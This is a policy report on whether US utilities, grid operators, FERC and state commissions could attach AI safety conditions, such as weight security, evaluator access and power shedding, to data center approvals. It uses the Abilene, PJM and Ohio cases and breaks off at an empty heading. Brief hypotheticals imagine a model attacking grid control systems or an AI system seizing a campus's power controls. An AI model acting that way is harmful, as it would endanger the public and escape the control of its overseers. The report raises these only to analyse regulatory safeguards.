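# Utilities, grid operators and permitting authorities as a check on frontier AI in the United States

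## What approvals does a very large AI campus need, and who grants them?

A small number of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their time, by running enormous quantities of data through many thousands of specialized chips, a process called training. A company needs no federal license to train a model of any size in the United States. It does need land, electricity and, if it burns fuel on site, an air pollution permit. City councils, electric utilities, grid operators and environmental agencies decide whether it gets them. Lawmakers gave these bodies their powers to plan towns, regulate monopolies and limit pollution, mostly long before anyone trained a large model. Since 2024, US officials and advocates have discussed whether the same approvals could also include requirements about AI.

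These bodies matter to AI because AI data centers use so much power. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts (MW). It belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. *Build AI in America* (Anthropic, 2025) forecast that Anthropic would use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Anthropic develops the Claude models and wrote the report to argue for faster permits, so it had a reason to stress the bottleneck. Still, the outside forecasts it collected are also high, including one from the RAND Corporation of 117 GW for AI worldwide by 2028.

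Training also concentrates electricity demand. Developers can run a finished model at many smaller sites near their customers, but they still train the largest models mainly inside single data centers, because the chips work together on one calculation and need fast links to each other. One utility or one town can therefore hold up a frontier training campus, meaning a data center site large enough to train a model at or near the state of the art.

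### Who runs the grid

A utility delivers electricity in a territory, in most places as a monopoly with a duty to serve customers there on non-discriminatory terms. Its tariff is the filed set of rates, terms and conditions for that service. State utility commissions regulate retail service and rates, and many also decide where power plants can be built. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Both state and federal regulators require rates and terms to be just and reasonable, which roughly means that rates are high enough to cover prudent costs and a fair return, but no higher.

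Regional grid operators, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, run their regions' transmission networks and power markets under FERC's oversight. Interconnection is the approved physical connection of a customer or a power plant to the grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), whose network lies within the state, answers for most purposes to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, not to FERC.

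### Abilene, from land deal to switch-on

The best-documented example of a frontier campus going through approval by these bodies is in Abilene, a West Texas city of about 120,000 people. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Lancium, a Houston energy company, secured the land and the grid connection. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, builds and develops the campus. Oracle leases it and runs the computing infrastructure, and OpenAI is the end customer, according to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy analytics firm Cleanview.

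In December 2021 the city of Abilene and Taylor County approved a Lancium campus of about 800 acres, as the Development Corporation of Abilene announced in *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021). The campus was planned to start at 200 MW, with room to grow past a gigawatt, for Bitcoin mining and "other energy-intensive applications." The city then annexed more than 800 acres, and Lancium built a 200 MW substation, according to the Texas Economic Development Corporation (2024). Annexation let the city zone the land, a power Texas counties mostly lack. In June 2024 the city, the county and the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) amended their agreements with Lancium to allow a larger campus, and crews began clearing land the same month.

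Sources disagree about the zoning of the AI campus in Abilene, Texas. MMCG's *Regulatory Journey of Frontier AI Data Centers*, a consultancy's survey, describes the site as already zoned for industry, with no rezoning hearings necessary. But the agenda in the City of Abilene's *Jul 24, 2025 City Council* (2025) lists a final reading on the owner's request to change the buffer area around a planned development district at 617 FM 2404. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) gives that address for the campus's ninth building, a $6.3 billion structure. The city's own agenda is the better evidence. A planned development district is zoning that a city writes for one site, which gives officials room to bargain. The City of Round Rock, also in Texas, tells residents that the process gives it more control over a data center than standard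 zoning would. Its terms for one project covered where the generators could go and the trunk width of the evergreens along the southern boundary.

Getting power took two approvals, one from the local wires company and one from ERCOT. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) sets out the current sequence for a large load, which in Texas means a single site with peak demand of 75 MW or more:

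1. The customer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines and pays a fee.
2. That company models the network with the new load attached, to find out whether lines overload or voltages become unstable, both in normal running and after a failure elsewhere.
3. ERCOT has ten business days to comment on the draft study, which it can extend by 20, and ten more to rule on the final version. If the network needs upgrades, the customer may raise its demand only as each one enters service.
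4. The customer has 180 days to sign the agreements, post financial security and give notice to start construction. If it misses the deadline, ERCOT can begin to cancel the project.
5. ERCOT decides separately whether the site may switch on, after checking its data feeds and how its equipment behaves when voltage dips.

A project may have to be modeled again when another large load is proposed nearby, because adding or omitting one gigawatt-scale load changes the results for everyone in the area. ERCOT says these repeat studies are often unavoidable. The wires company also sets entry terms. AEP Texas, the American Electric Power (AEP) company that serves Abilene's campus, requires proof of financial capability, construction money up front, control of the site, and disclosure of any overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

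Most of these rules took effect in December 2025, so Abilene would have gone through the looser interim procedure that ERCOT had run since March 2022. By March 2025, Lancium reported that both AEP and ERCOT had approved the full 1,200 MW. This is the developer's own claim, made in *765 kV* (2025), a slide deck urging the Texas commission to support new high-voltage lines. MMCG describes ERCOT as only peripherally involved because the campus makes its own power. Here too the filings are more convincing, and Crusoe itself has said that the site connects directly to the ERCOT grid, with gas turbines alongside.

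Few applicants get as far as Abilene did. In November 2025 ERCOT counted 5,302 MW of large loads that had switched on since 2022, about 2% of the load in its process, which implies a queue on the order of 250 GW. The other 98% can't be counted as refusals, because ERCOT had yet to receive a study for most of the queue.

The turbines needed permits from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build AI power plants* found that the developers obtained minor permits in 2024 for ten gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators. Texas issues such permits without public notice, a comment period or an environmental study. A year later the developers applied to add 41 turbines and 18 generators under a major permit, which requires public comment and a full review. Cleanview instead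 dates the first air filing to January 2025. By either account, construction began before neighbors had a formal chance to object to the power plant.

Documents from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality give a sense of what an air regulator considers. In the agency's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, Crusoe lists how many tons of each pollutant the new equipment would emit in a year, including 760 tons of nitrogen oxides, and the catalysts that would reduce them. Another application at the campus, which the agency also summarizes, would let five turbines burn diesel for up to 200 hours in any twelve months. Neither summary covers the computing that the electricity is for.

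Water and federal law played little part in the Abilene approvals. MMCG reports that the developers needed no water permit because the campus cools its chips with a closed loop, which takes about a million gallons of city water to fill and some 12,000 gallons per building each year to top up. MMCG makes errors elsewhere about Abilene, so this account needs some caution. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) explains that the federal government does not expressly regulate data centers, although a project may need approvals under the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the main federal review law, applies to major actions by federal agencies. The state's record for the ninth building describes a privately funded project on private land, so there is no obvious federal action to review.

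The first 200 MW started running in September 2025, fifteen months after crews began clearing the land and nearly four years after the city and county approved a Bitcoin campus. The first 360 MW of on-site gas generation was complete in January 2026.

The company that trains the models may hold none of the approvals. At Abilene, for example, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Change of Name/Ownership* (2025) form moves an air permit for the site to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, whose contact has a Crusoe email address. A condition on AI in that permit would bind a property association that does not train models, and would affect OpenAI only through its contracts with other companies. Tenants can also change their plans while the site and its permits remain in place. OpenAI dropped a 600 MW expansion at Abilene in early 2026, as Argus Media reported in *Stargate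 stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026).

### The approvals side by side

Not every city is as willing as Abilene was. Community Impact's *Proposed data center denied by San Marcos planning and zoning commission* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the planning commission of San Marcos, Texas, rejected a request to rezone about 200 acres for a data center. The city council also rejected the rezoning in August. A local refusal need not be final, though, because the landowner then brought the proposal back, according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *Data Center proposal returns to council*. Frontier AI campuses meet resistance too. MMCG recounts that planners in St. Joseph County, Indiana, voted 7–0 in 2025 against rezoning more than 1,000 acres of farmland to expand an Amazon campus that Anthropic uses for training.

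Developers can pursue most approvals in parallel. Anthropic says they generally need every approval except interconnection before starting construction. It also says a campus cannot run at full capacity until it has them all, though some on-site generation can let it open early at partial capacity. The slowest approval therefore tends to determine when the campus reaches full capacity.

Published interconnection times may not apply to customers that draw power from the grid. The White House's median of five years appears to describe power plants joining the grid, and Anthropic's range of four to six years explicitly concerns generation.

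| Approval | Who grants it | What the body decides | How long it takes | Can the body refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local zoning, sometimes with annexation | City council or county board, usually after a planning commission's vote | Whether the land may hold a data center, and on what terms for buffers, noise and layout | Varies widely; can take years (White House) | Yes, as San Marcos did |
| Utility service agreement | The local utility, under its tariff | Whether the customer can pay, controls the site and will fund the equipment | In Texas, 180 days to sign after the grid study | Rarely outright, because of the duty to serve; it can insist on money and wait for upgrades |
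| Grid study | The regional grid operator, with the local utility doing the modeling | Whether the network can carry the load reliably | In Texas, review periods of 10 to 30 business days, plus the modeling and any repeat study; new lines average about four years (White House) | It can cap or postpone the load, cancel a lapsed project and withhold permission to switch on |
| Air permit | State or local environmental agency | How much of each pollutant the site may emit, and with what controls | Quick for minor permits; about six months for xAI's turbines in Memphis (MMCG) | Yes, if the application fails the pollution rules |
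| Water permit | US Army Corps of Engineers for federal wetlands; state agencies for discharges; the city for supply | Whether the project may fill wetlands or discharge waste, and whether supply is adequate | About 1.5 to 2 years for a wetlands permit (White House) | Yes; some sites need no permit |
| Federal environmental review, if any | The federal agency whose money, land or authorization the project uses | What the environmental effects would be | About four years for a full impact statement (White House) | The review itself grants nothing; the agency can decline to act afterward |
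| Federal land lease, if any | The agency that holds the land, such as the Energy or Defense Department | Whether to lease, to whom and on what terms | No settled norm; a January 2025 executive order set up the process for AI sites | Yes, as landowner |

Two of the rows apply only to some projects. A developer building on private land with private money can often avoid federal review. A developer that leases federal land has the federal government as its landlord. Anthropic recommends this option and points out that it avoids state and local zoning.

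### Safety conditions, and what delay can achieve

A safety condition is a requirement about the AI models that a developer trains at a site: their security, testing, reporting or scale. Limits on the site's power use, water, noise or emissions fall outside the term. Five conditions serve as test cases for the powers of each body:

1. Report who will train what at the site.
2. Meet a security standard for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model.
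3. Admit independent evaluators to examine the models.
4. Be able to shed power, meaning to cut consumption quickly, on a government order.
5. Obtain approval before any training run above a compute threshold, compute being the total amount of calculation that goes into a model.

Cutting a campus's power is the check closest to what grid bodies already do. ERCOT plans to connect some data centers only on the condition that it may curtail them when they threaten the grid's stability. An order to halt a dangerous training run could use the same equipment, but for a reason unrelated to reliability. Requiring approval before training would be much further from existing practice, and local approval can come too early to cover training. The city and county approved the Abilene campus before anyone had planned to train a model there. ERCOT does require a new review when a project changes materially,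 but the example it gives is a data center that becomes a hydrogen plant. A switch from mining Bitcoin to training models would seem to matter to ERCOT only if it changed the size, timing or electrical behavior of the load.

All of these bodies can delay a developer. Argus Media reported that in August 2026 ERCOT suspended its first batch study of large loads after a letter from Governor Greg Abbott about data centers, and that developers did not learn on August 7, as they had expected, whether they had a place in it. With a 2028 training run at stake, a developer might well accept many conditions to avoid a wait like that, including some that no regulator could order. But a body's legal authority to impose a given condition depends on the statute behind the approval. The Texas environmental agency can limit diesel hours because it regulates the state's air, and ERCOT can hold back a campus's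 demand because the lines cannot yet carry it. Neither power clearly extends to how OpenAI guards its model weights, even if ERCOT could keep the building that houses them without power for a year.

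## What can FERC and regional grid operators require of a data center?

Outside Texas, most grid approvals rest on the Federal Power Act, whose main electricity provisions date from 1935. Section 201 gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to a company that will resell the power), and leaves retail sales, local distribution lines and the siting of power plants to the states. A data center consumes the power it buys, so it is normally a retail customer. Wilson and Li (2026) explain that factories, refineries and data centers have long answered mainly to state regulators, in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, a briefing from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher.

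A utility or grid operator that wants to charge a rate or impose a term files it under section 205, and FERC accepts it if it is just and reasonable and does not discriminate unduly among customers. Under section 206, FERC can examine terms already in force, either on a complaint or on its own initiative, and replace them if it finds them unjust or unduly discriminatory. FERC sometimes opens such a case by ordering a grid operator to "show cause," meaning to explain why its terms are still lawful.

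Neither section gives FERC a general power over electricity customers. FERC may regulate practices that affect the rates it oversees, but in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016) the Supreme Court approved a reading that limits this power to practices that affect those rates directly. FERC cited that case in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), where it also called itself "a creature of statute." A decision to train a larger AI model affects rates only indirectly, by raising electricity demand and eventually prices, as a decision to build a steel mill does. If indirect effects were enough, FERC could regulate almost any business in the country.

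FERC also expects grid operators to justify small changes. When PJM tried to double the deposit for one type of study from $25,000 to $50,000, FERC refused because PJM had not explained the increase, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Complainants must also prove their case. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it can serve them reliably. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026 because the monitor had not shown that PJM's terms were unlawful, according to the New York State Reliability Council's summary, *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026). Because the ruling rested on the burden of proof, it left open whether a grid operator could refuse a load that it cannot serve.

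### Co-location in PJM

FERC's recent data center cases began with the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Talen Energy, the plant's majority owner, had agreed to supply an Amazon data center next door directly, an arrangement called co-location. PJM filed an amended interconnection agreement that would have raised the directly supplied load from 300 MW to 480 MW. Two large utilities protested that other customers would pay for grid services the data center used.

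In November 2024 FERC rejected the amendment by two votes to one. The majority found that PJM had not shown why the agreement needed to depart from PJM's standard contract. The ruling did not ban co-location and was unrelated to what Amazon planned to compute, but it held up a project for one of the largest AI companies over contract terms. In 2025 Talen and Amazon announced that they would move to an arrangement that delivers the power over the grid.

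FERC then opened a section 206 case on PJM's co-location rules in general, and decided it on December 18, 2025. It found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear and consistent terms for generators that serve co-located loads and for customers that take transmission service on behalf of those loads. Their absence had led to unequal treatment, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025). In response to parties who argued that co-location was a matter for the states, FERC said that it alone oversees the interconnection of power plants to the interstate grid, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.

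In these rules, FERC's term "Eligible Customer" usually means the utility or supplier that takes transmission service and delivers power to the data center, not the data center itself. FERC's terms therefore reach the campus through its supplier. If an AI developer rents the campus, the terms reach it through both the supplier and the campus owner.

Under the December order and a June 2026 order on rehearing, a co-located data center in PJM can get conventional grid service or have its supplier choose among three new kinds:

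- Interim service lets a campus draw power before the grid upgrades it needs are finished, if it can cut back when told to.
- Firm contract demand service guarantees grid power up to an agreed limit, which can be below what the campus consumes.
- Non-firm contract demand service is available only when there is spare transmission capacity and no emergency. It carries no charge for generating capacity, since PJM does not plan to have power plants ready for that load.

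Both contract demand services require a protection scheme that limits how much power the campus can draw, and a meter separate from the generator's, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Before an existing power plant can serve a campus, it must also go through studies of overheating, short circuits and stability, and the developer pays for any upgrades.

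FERC also limited a billing practice called netting. A campus with its own generators had been able to subtract all of their output from its consumption when PJM calculated its transmission charges. FERC was concerned that such a campus would rely on the grid whenever its generators failed. The National Law Review reports that in June 2026 FERC accepted a limit of 50 MW of load at any one electrical location, with exemptions for contracts that predate the December order and for some factories whose production stops when their generator does. A 1,000 MW campus built under the new rules would have to pay for grid service it could once have avoided paying for, even if its turbines ran all year.

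### The Energy Secretary's larger claim

In October 2025, while the PJM case was still under way, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to go much further. Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act lets the Secretary propose rules to FERC, although only FERC can adopt them. Wright sent an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks for comment on ideas before an agency proposes a rule. It covered loads above 20 MW. The law firm White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* lists the main ideas as standard study deposits, joint studies of loads and generators, and a requirement that each new load pay 100% of the cost of the network upgrades it needs. FERC also asked for comment on whether data centers that agree to cut their consumption should get studies within 60 days.

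The legal claim behind the proposal was new. The Energy Department acknowledged that FERC had historically avoided regulating the connection of loads, as opposed to power plants, and argued that it should now do so. Wilson and Li set out four grounds for this:

1. Connecting a large load is a critical part of open access to the transmission system, just as connecting a generator is.
2. These connections directly affect wholesale rates, which FERC regulates.
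3. Federal rules on connections would leave retail sales and siting to the states.
4. A large load that asks to connect is asking for transmission service, which FERC also regulates.

State regulators objected. If FERC had adopted the claim, the agreement that connects a data center to the grid would have become a federal document, with terms that applied to the campus itself. That would have been the most natural place in federal energy law to put a condition about AI. But each term would have had to be just and reasonable, and the department's principles dealt only with speed, cost and reliability.

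### Six orders in place of a national rule

FERC collected more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties. Just before its June 2026 meeting, it took the national rule off the agenda, according to White & Case. On June 18 it issued six show-cause orders under section 206 to PJM, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) in the central states, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), and the grid operators of California, New York and New England. These regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load. The orders do not apply to ERCOT, where the Abilene campus is located, or to much of the Southeast and Northwest.

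Region-by-region orders were faster than a national rule and left room for differences between markets. Wilson and Li add that the orders are easier to defend against state challenges because FERC addressed them only to grid operators it already regulated. FERC also chose a narrow legal ground. It claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission service to large loads, because those studies determine which upgrades the grid needs and the cost of those upgrades goes into federal rates. It left to the states the terms of retail sales, the choice of who may sell to retail customers, and the siting and construction of data centers.

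FERC left the wider claim open, writing that it did not need to settle its authority over other aspects of large loads "at this time." Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would not hesitate to use the full extent of its transmission jurisdiction "if our hand is forced."

For these orders, a large load is a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. It connects at more than 69 kilovolts and is not co-located with a power plant. FERC gave each operator 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes on five subjects:

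| Subject | What FERC told operators to add, or to justify leaving out | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, studies and operating rules | Studies within 60 to 90 days; application fees and growing financial commitments; disclosure of duplicate requests; live demand data and remote disconnection | Access and reliability |
| Cost transparency and recovery | Published upgrade costs; contracts with minimum payments backed by credit | Cost |
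| Co-location and on-site generation | Charges for some grid services based on full consumption; limits on netting | Cost and reliability |
| Flexible loads | New services for customers that can limit what they draw | Access and reliability |
| Generators that serve nearby loads | Faster studies of a generator together with a load no more than two substations away | Access |

PJM's order leaves out co-location because the separate PJM case covers it.

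Nothing in the table concerns what a data center computes, but some of it partly matches two of the five safety conditions set out earlier, those on reporting and on shedding power. FERC wants grid operators to collect information about each large load, including hourly demand forecasts and live meter readings, so that engineers can study the network. A campus occupied by one training run for months would probably draw power in a different pattern from a campus that answers users' questions, so a grid operator might be able to tell roughly when a developer was training. It would not learn anything about the model.

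Remote disconnection comes even closer to a control on AI development. The orders contemplate equipment, paid for by the customer, that would let grid operators disconnect a large load remotely. But a tariff term written for reliability would not authorize anyone to use it to halt a training run. None of the five subjects includes anything like security standards for model weights, independent evaluators or approval before training.

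### The October ruling on PJM's curtailment plan

PJM soon tested how much a grid operator could require on reliability grounds. Its last two auctions for future generating capacity had fallen short, the second by 6,831 MW for the year beginning in mid-2028. In July 2026 its board announced a package of measures, and on August 13 PJM asked FERC to approve several of them.

The central proposal was a service for new large loads that did not bring their own new generating capacity. These customers could connect, but they would have to reduce consumption or switch to backup generators when supplies ran dangerously short. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that PJM would call on them before existing customers who had volunteered to cut back. To leave a role for the states, PJM would assign each affected zone an amount of load to cut,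 and the states and local distributors would decide which retail customers to cut, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*. In its filing, PJM (2026) defended the requirement to bring capacity as a just and reasonable condition for keeping the system reliable.

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan, including the curtailment service and the rules on bringing new capacity. It approved a registry of loads of 50 MW or more, which records each facility's location, capacity supply and schedule for increasing its demand. FERC objected that the curtailment service would encroach on the states' authority over retail rates and seemed to discriminate against large loads, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before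 ordinary customers, but said that state regulators must write that rule, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports.

Ten days earlier, by contrast, FERC had accepted another part of the package. PJM had proposed to buy new capacity itself, through commitments of up to 15 years, to fill the same shortfall. FERC suspended the proposal until February 2027 while it examines how PJM would divide the cost, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. FERC's authority centers on wholesale power purchases, not on deciding which retail customers lose service, even in a shortage.

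After the October ruling, a safety condition in a grid operator's tariff looks very hard to defend. PJM's rule concerned electricity, was a response to a measured shortage and let the states choose the customers, and FERC still found that it went too far. A rule that PJM will serve a campus only if the developer lets evaluators examine its models would also be a condition on a retail customer's service, and it would have none of those points in its favor. The Supreme Court set a related limit in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), which let FERC's predecessor consider utilities' discriminatory hiring only to the extent that it affected their rates.

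The finding on discrimination supports the same conclusion. Federal law allows different terms for customers whose demands on the grid differ, such as a load that can cut its consumption quickly and one that cannot. If a 500 MW training campus and a 500 MW aluminum smelter had the same demand pattern and the same ability to cut back, a grid operator would have trouble justifying a condition that applied only to the campus. It would be even harder to justify treating two electrically identical data centers differently because only one trained frontier models.

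FERC could still draw the line elsewhere in a later case, and PJM could return with a narrower plan. Much of the October ruling also protects state authority, so it does not prevent a state from ordering data centers to cut their power use first.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act separately lets the Energy Department issue orders during a shortage of electricity or a similar emergency. Days after the ruling, the department issued an order for October 13 to 16 that let PJM tell specific power plants to run and, as a last resort, call on backup generators, T&D World reports. An Energy Secretary who wanted to use this power to shut down a dangerous training run would have to describe the run as an emergency of that kind.

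### What the operators proposed in November

Responses to the June orders were due in August, but FERC offered pauses of up to 90 days, and most of the operators filed in mid-November 2026. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's review dated December 1, finds that the filings use similar tools but do not amount to a national tariff. FERC had not yet approved them, and comment periods were still open.

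PJM proposed a Fast Energization Process that would study new loads and new generators in a single 12-month cycle. It expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA. A data center that wanted to connect sooner could take one of the three curtailable services created for co-located loads, but it would have to show that it could reduce its demand within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one failure and end it after a second.

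Other regions concentrate on who pays:

- SPP would limit the upgrade costs that it spreads across the region to $500,000 per MW of requested load or $25 million, whichever is lower. For any load above 50 MW the $25 million limit applies. If connecting a gigawatt campus required $300 million of such upgrades, the requesting customer would owe $275 million, over as long as 40 years and with financial security.
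- MISO proposes standard cost recovery agreements, security tied to the upgrades a load requires, and a public dashboard.
- New England would charge an exit fee and require credit support. It would also require customers that want firm service to bring new power supply.

New England's supply requirement is an early test of what the October ruling means. FERC had just rejected PJM's rules on bringing new capacity, but the two plans may differ enough that FERC will accept New England's. California would leave local utilities in charge of connections and add an interim flexible option. New York proposes firm and non-firm service, plus a tier for loads that draw nothing from the grid.

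SPP has also proposed the most severe form of curtailable service, the Price Adaptive Load Service, whose customers would have to cut their load to zero whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour. A developer on a deadline would probably not run a frontier training campus on those terms, but might accept PJM's five-minute rule for a year or two to start earlier. If FERC approves these services, large campuses will have the equipment and a contractual duty to shed power at short notice. The contracts will also specify when the operator may ask them to do so, and the proposed triggers are grid conditions and prices.

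### Could a dangerous model count as a threat to the grid?

A safety advocate could accept all of this and still argue that one kind of AI risk falls within FERC's responsibility. A model skilled at hacking might break into utilities' control systems and cause a blackout, or help someone else do so. The advocate could say that if FERC may set rules for the voltage at which a data center disconnects, it should also be able to set rules for a model that could bring down the grid.

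The best statutory basis for this argument is section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005 after a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Under section 215, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body that FERC oversees, writes mandatory reliability standards. FERC approves them or sends them back, and can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject. The section covers users of the bulk power system as well as its owners and operators, expressly includes cybersecurity, and applies in Texas. A campus that draws a gigawatt from high-voltage lines is plausibly a user. On this view, FERC could order a standard requiring such users to protect their model weights from theft and test their models for the ability to attack the grid.

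The statute's definitions make it difficult for NERC to regulate AI developers through reliability standards. A reliability standard is a requirement for the reliable operation of the bulk power system. Congress defined reliable operation as keeping the system's equipment within its thermal, voltage and stability limits, so that a sudden disturbance, including a cyberattack, does not cause "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading failures." The cybersecurity clause concerns the protection of grid facilities. NERC can require a utility to secure its control room against intruders, whatever tools they use, but a standard for the companies that make those tools would be a different kind of rule. The reasoning that would let NERC regulate an AI developer would also let it regulate any software company that used enough electricity and whose product hackers might misuse.

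The standard would also miss much of the danger, because the threat a model poses to the grid doesn't depend on whether its developer uses the grid. A model trained in Ohio, abroad or on a campus with no grid connection can attack an Ohio utility from any computer with internet access. Even a court sympathetic to the argument would have to explain why the duty should depend on where the campus gets its power.

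The "ride-through" rules PJM filed in November are a better precedent for computer-specific rules. Ride-through rules require equipment to stay connected through brief disturbances. When the voltage on a line dips for a fraction of a second, a data center may switch to its batteries and generators to protect its equipment. If many large sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand, and the imbalance can spread. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM wrote its rules for large computational loads after an incident in its region on July 22, 2026. A federal tariff may therefore come to treat computing as its own category. But PJM's reason is how computing sites behave electrically, and that reason applies whether a site trains models or mines Bitcoin.

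Reliability law could support one requirement closer to AI safety. A person or AI system that took over the power controls of a gigawatt campus could make its demand disappear or return instantly, with effects much like a failed ride-through. FERC could plausibly order NERC to write a standard that protects those controls, because the harm would reach the grid directly through the campus's connection. The standard would cover the breakers and the software that operates them, and a developer could comply without telling NERC what it was training.

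## What can state utility commissions and utilities require?

FERC's October 2026 ruling left the terms of retail electric service to the states. State utility commissions, unlike FERC, therefore have a direct say over the contract between a campus and the utility that supplies it. They use that power under rules that predate FERC and govern what a monopoly may demand of customers who cannot buy from anyone else.

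### The duty to serve

A utility must serve everyone in its territory who meets the terms of its tariff. Texas law, for example, requires a utility to serve "every consumer" in the area its certificate covers. This duty persists in states where customers may choose their electricity supplier. In Ohio, a customer who picks no supplier still gets power from the local utility, according to Athens Independent's coverage of an order about data centers.

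State law also forbids undue discrimination. An Ohio utility may not subject any customer to "undue or unreasonable prejudice or disadvantage." As under federal law, terms may differ when the service differs. A factory that takes power at high voltage usually pays less per unit than a house because it costs less to supply, but a utility can't charge a newspaper extra because of its editorials. Training a large model is legal, so a developer can claim the same protection. A utility that refused to connect a data center until outside evaluators had examined the developer's models would face the same objection as a grid operator would, that the condition is unrelated to supplying power.

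Rate law leaves some room for other purposes. Many states allow discounted rates for new employers, which reflect jobs policy more than the cost of service. A safety advocate could argue that these discounts are a precedent for placing burdens on a data center campus because its models are dangerous. But legislatures have usually authorized the discounts by statute, and a commission would need comparable authority to impose a safety condition.

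Utilities also have little reason to propose such conditions. A utility earns a return on much of what it builds to serve a campus, and it probably employs no one who could judge a plan for securing model weights.

The duty to serve doesn't entitle a customer to power immediately. AEP Ohio, the sister company of the utility that serves the Abilene campus, stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio while the state commission considered new terms for them. AEP said it did so to protect the grid and its other customers. A utility can delay a whole category of customers if it can cite a shortage of capacity and has a case before its commission to resolve it.

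### How a commission decides: AEP Ohio's data center tariff

That case began as most tariff cases do, with a filing by the utility. On May 14, 2024, AEP Ohio applied to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for new data center tariffs. Other groups then intervened, meaning they joined the case with the right to present evidence, question witnesses and appeal. Ohio law allows anyone the case may adversely affect to intervene.

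The parties filed two separate settlements in October 2024. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center company and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, signed one, along with several energy suppliers and a manufacturers' group. The other's signers included AEP Ohio, PUCO's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and an organization for low-income customers. PUCO held an evidentiary hearing in December and January, and a public hearing in Columbus. On July 9, 2025, it adopted the settlement that AEP Ohio had signed and told the company to lift its moratorium as soon as possible (PUCO 2025).

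A party that loses a case before PUCO must ask it for a rehearing before appealing to the Ohio Supreme Court, which can reverse an order that it finds unlawful or unreasonable. Appeal procedures differ in other states, but judges generally defer to a commission on technical questions if the record supports its findings. An intervenor who wants a condition to survive an appeal therefore has to present evidence for it at the commission's hearing.

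The tariff that came out of this process contains the following terms:

- **Size:** It applies to new data centers and expansions above 25 MW, and to mobile data centers above 1 MW. Existing sites keep their old terms for now, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*.
- **Minimum payment:** A large data center pays for at least 85% of the capacity in its contract, whether or not it uses it. The law firm Vorys gives the previous minimum as 65%. Smaller sites get a sliding scale.
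- **Contract length:** The customer may take up to four years to reach full demand and must then stay for at least eight more.
- **Exit fee:** A customer that leaves early owes three years of minimum charges. This option opens only after an initial period.
- **Financial security:** The customer must show that it can meet these obligations. It must post more collateral unless it has strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the required amount.

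A campus that contracts for 500 MW would therefore pay for at least 425 MW every month once it finished ramping up. If the developer paused training for six months because of a safety concern, it would still owe the minimum. The charge is probably small compared with the cost of the idle chips, but it reduces the money saved by pausing.

Opponents called the tariff unlawful because it singles out data centers. Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff* (2025) describes the tariff as discriminatory and insufficiently supported by evidence, and says the association was considering an appeal. When opponents repeated these objections to PUCO, the commission answered that there were "actual, material differences" in the service data centers receive, News From The States reports. PUCO cited some 30,000 MW of potential data center demand and reliability problems in central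 Ohio that data centers in particular were causing.

This reasoning might support a separate customer class for training campuses. The chips in a training run work in step, so a campus's power demand can swing sharply as they start and stop together. If the swings damaged equipment or raised costs, a commission could justify special terms for sites that train models. Those terms would have to address the swings, for instance by requiring batteries to smooth them. PUCO's finding would give little support for requiring the same customers to admit model evaluators.

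### Who could ask for a safety condition?

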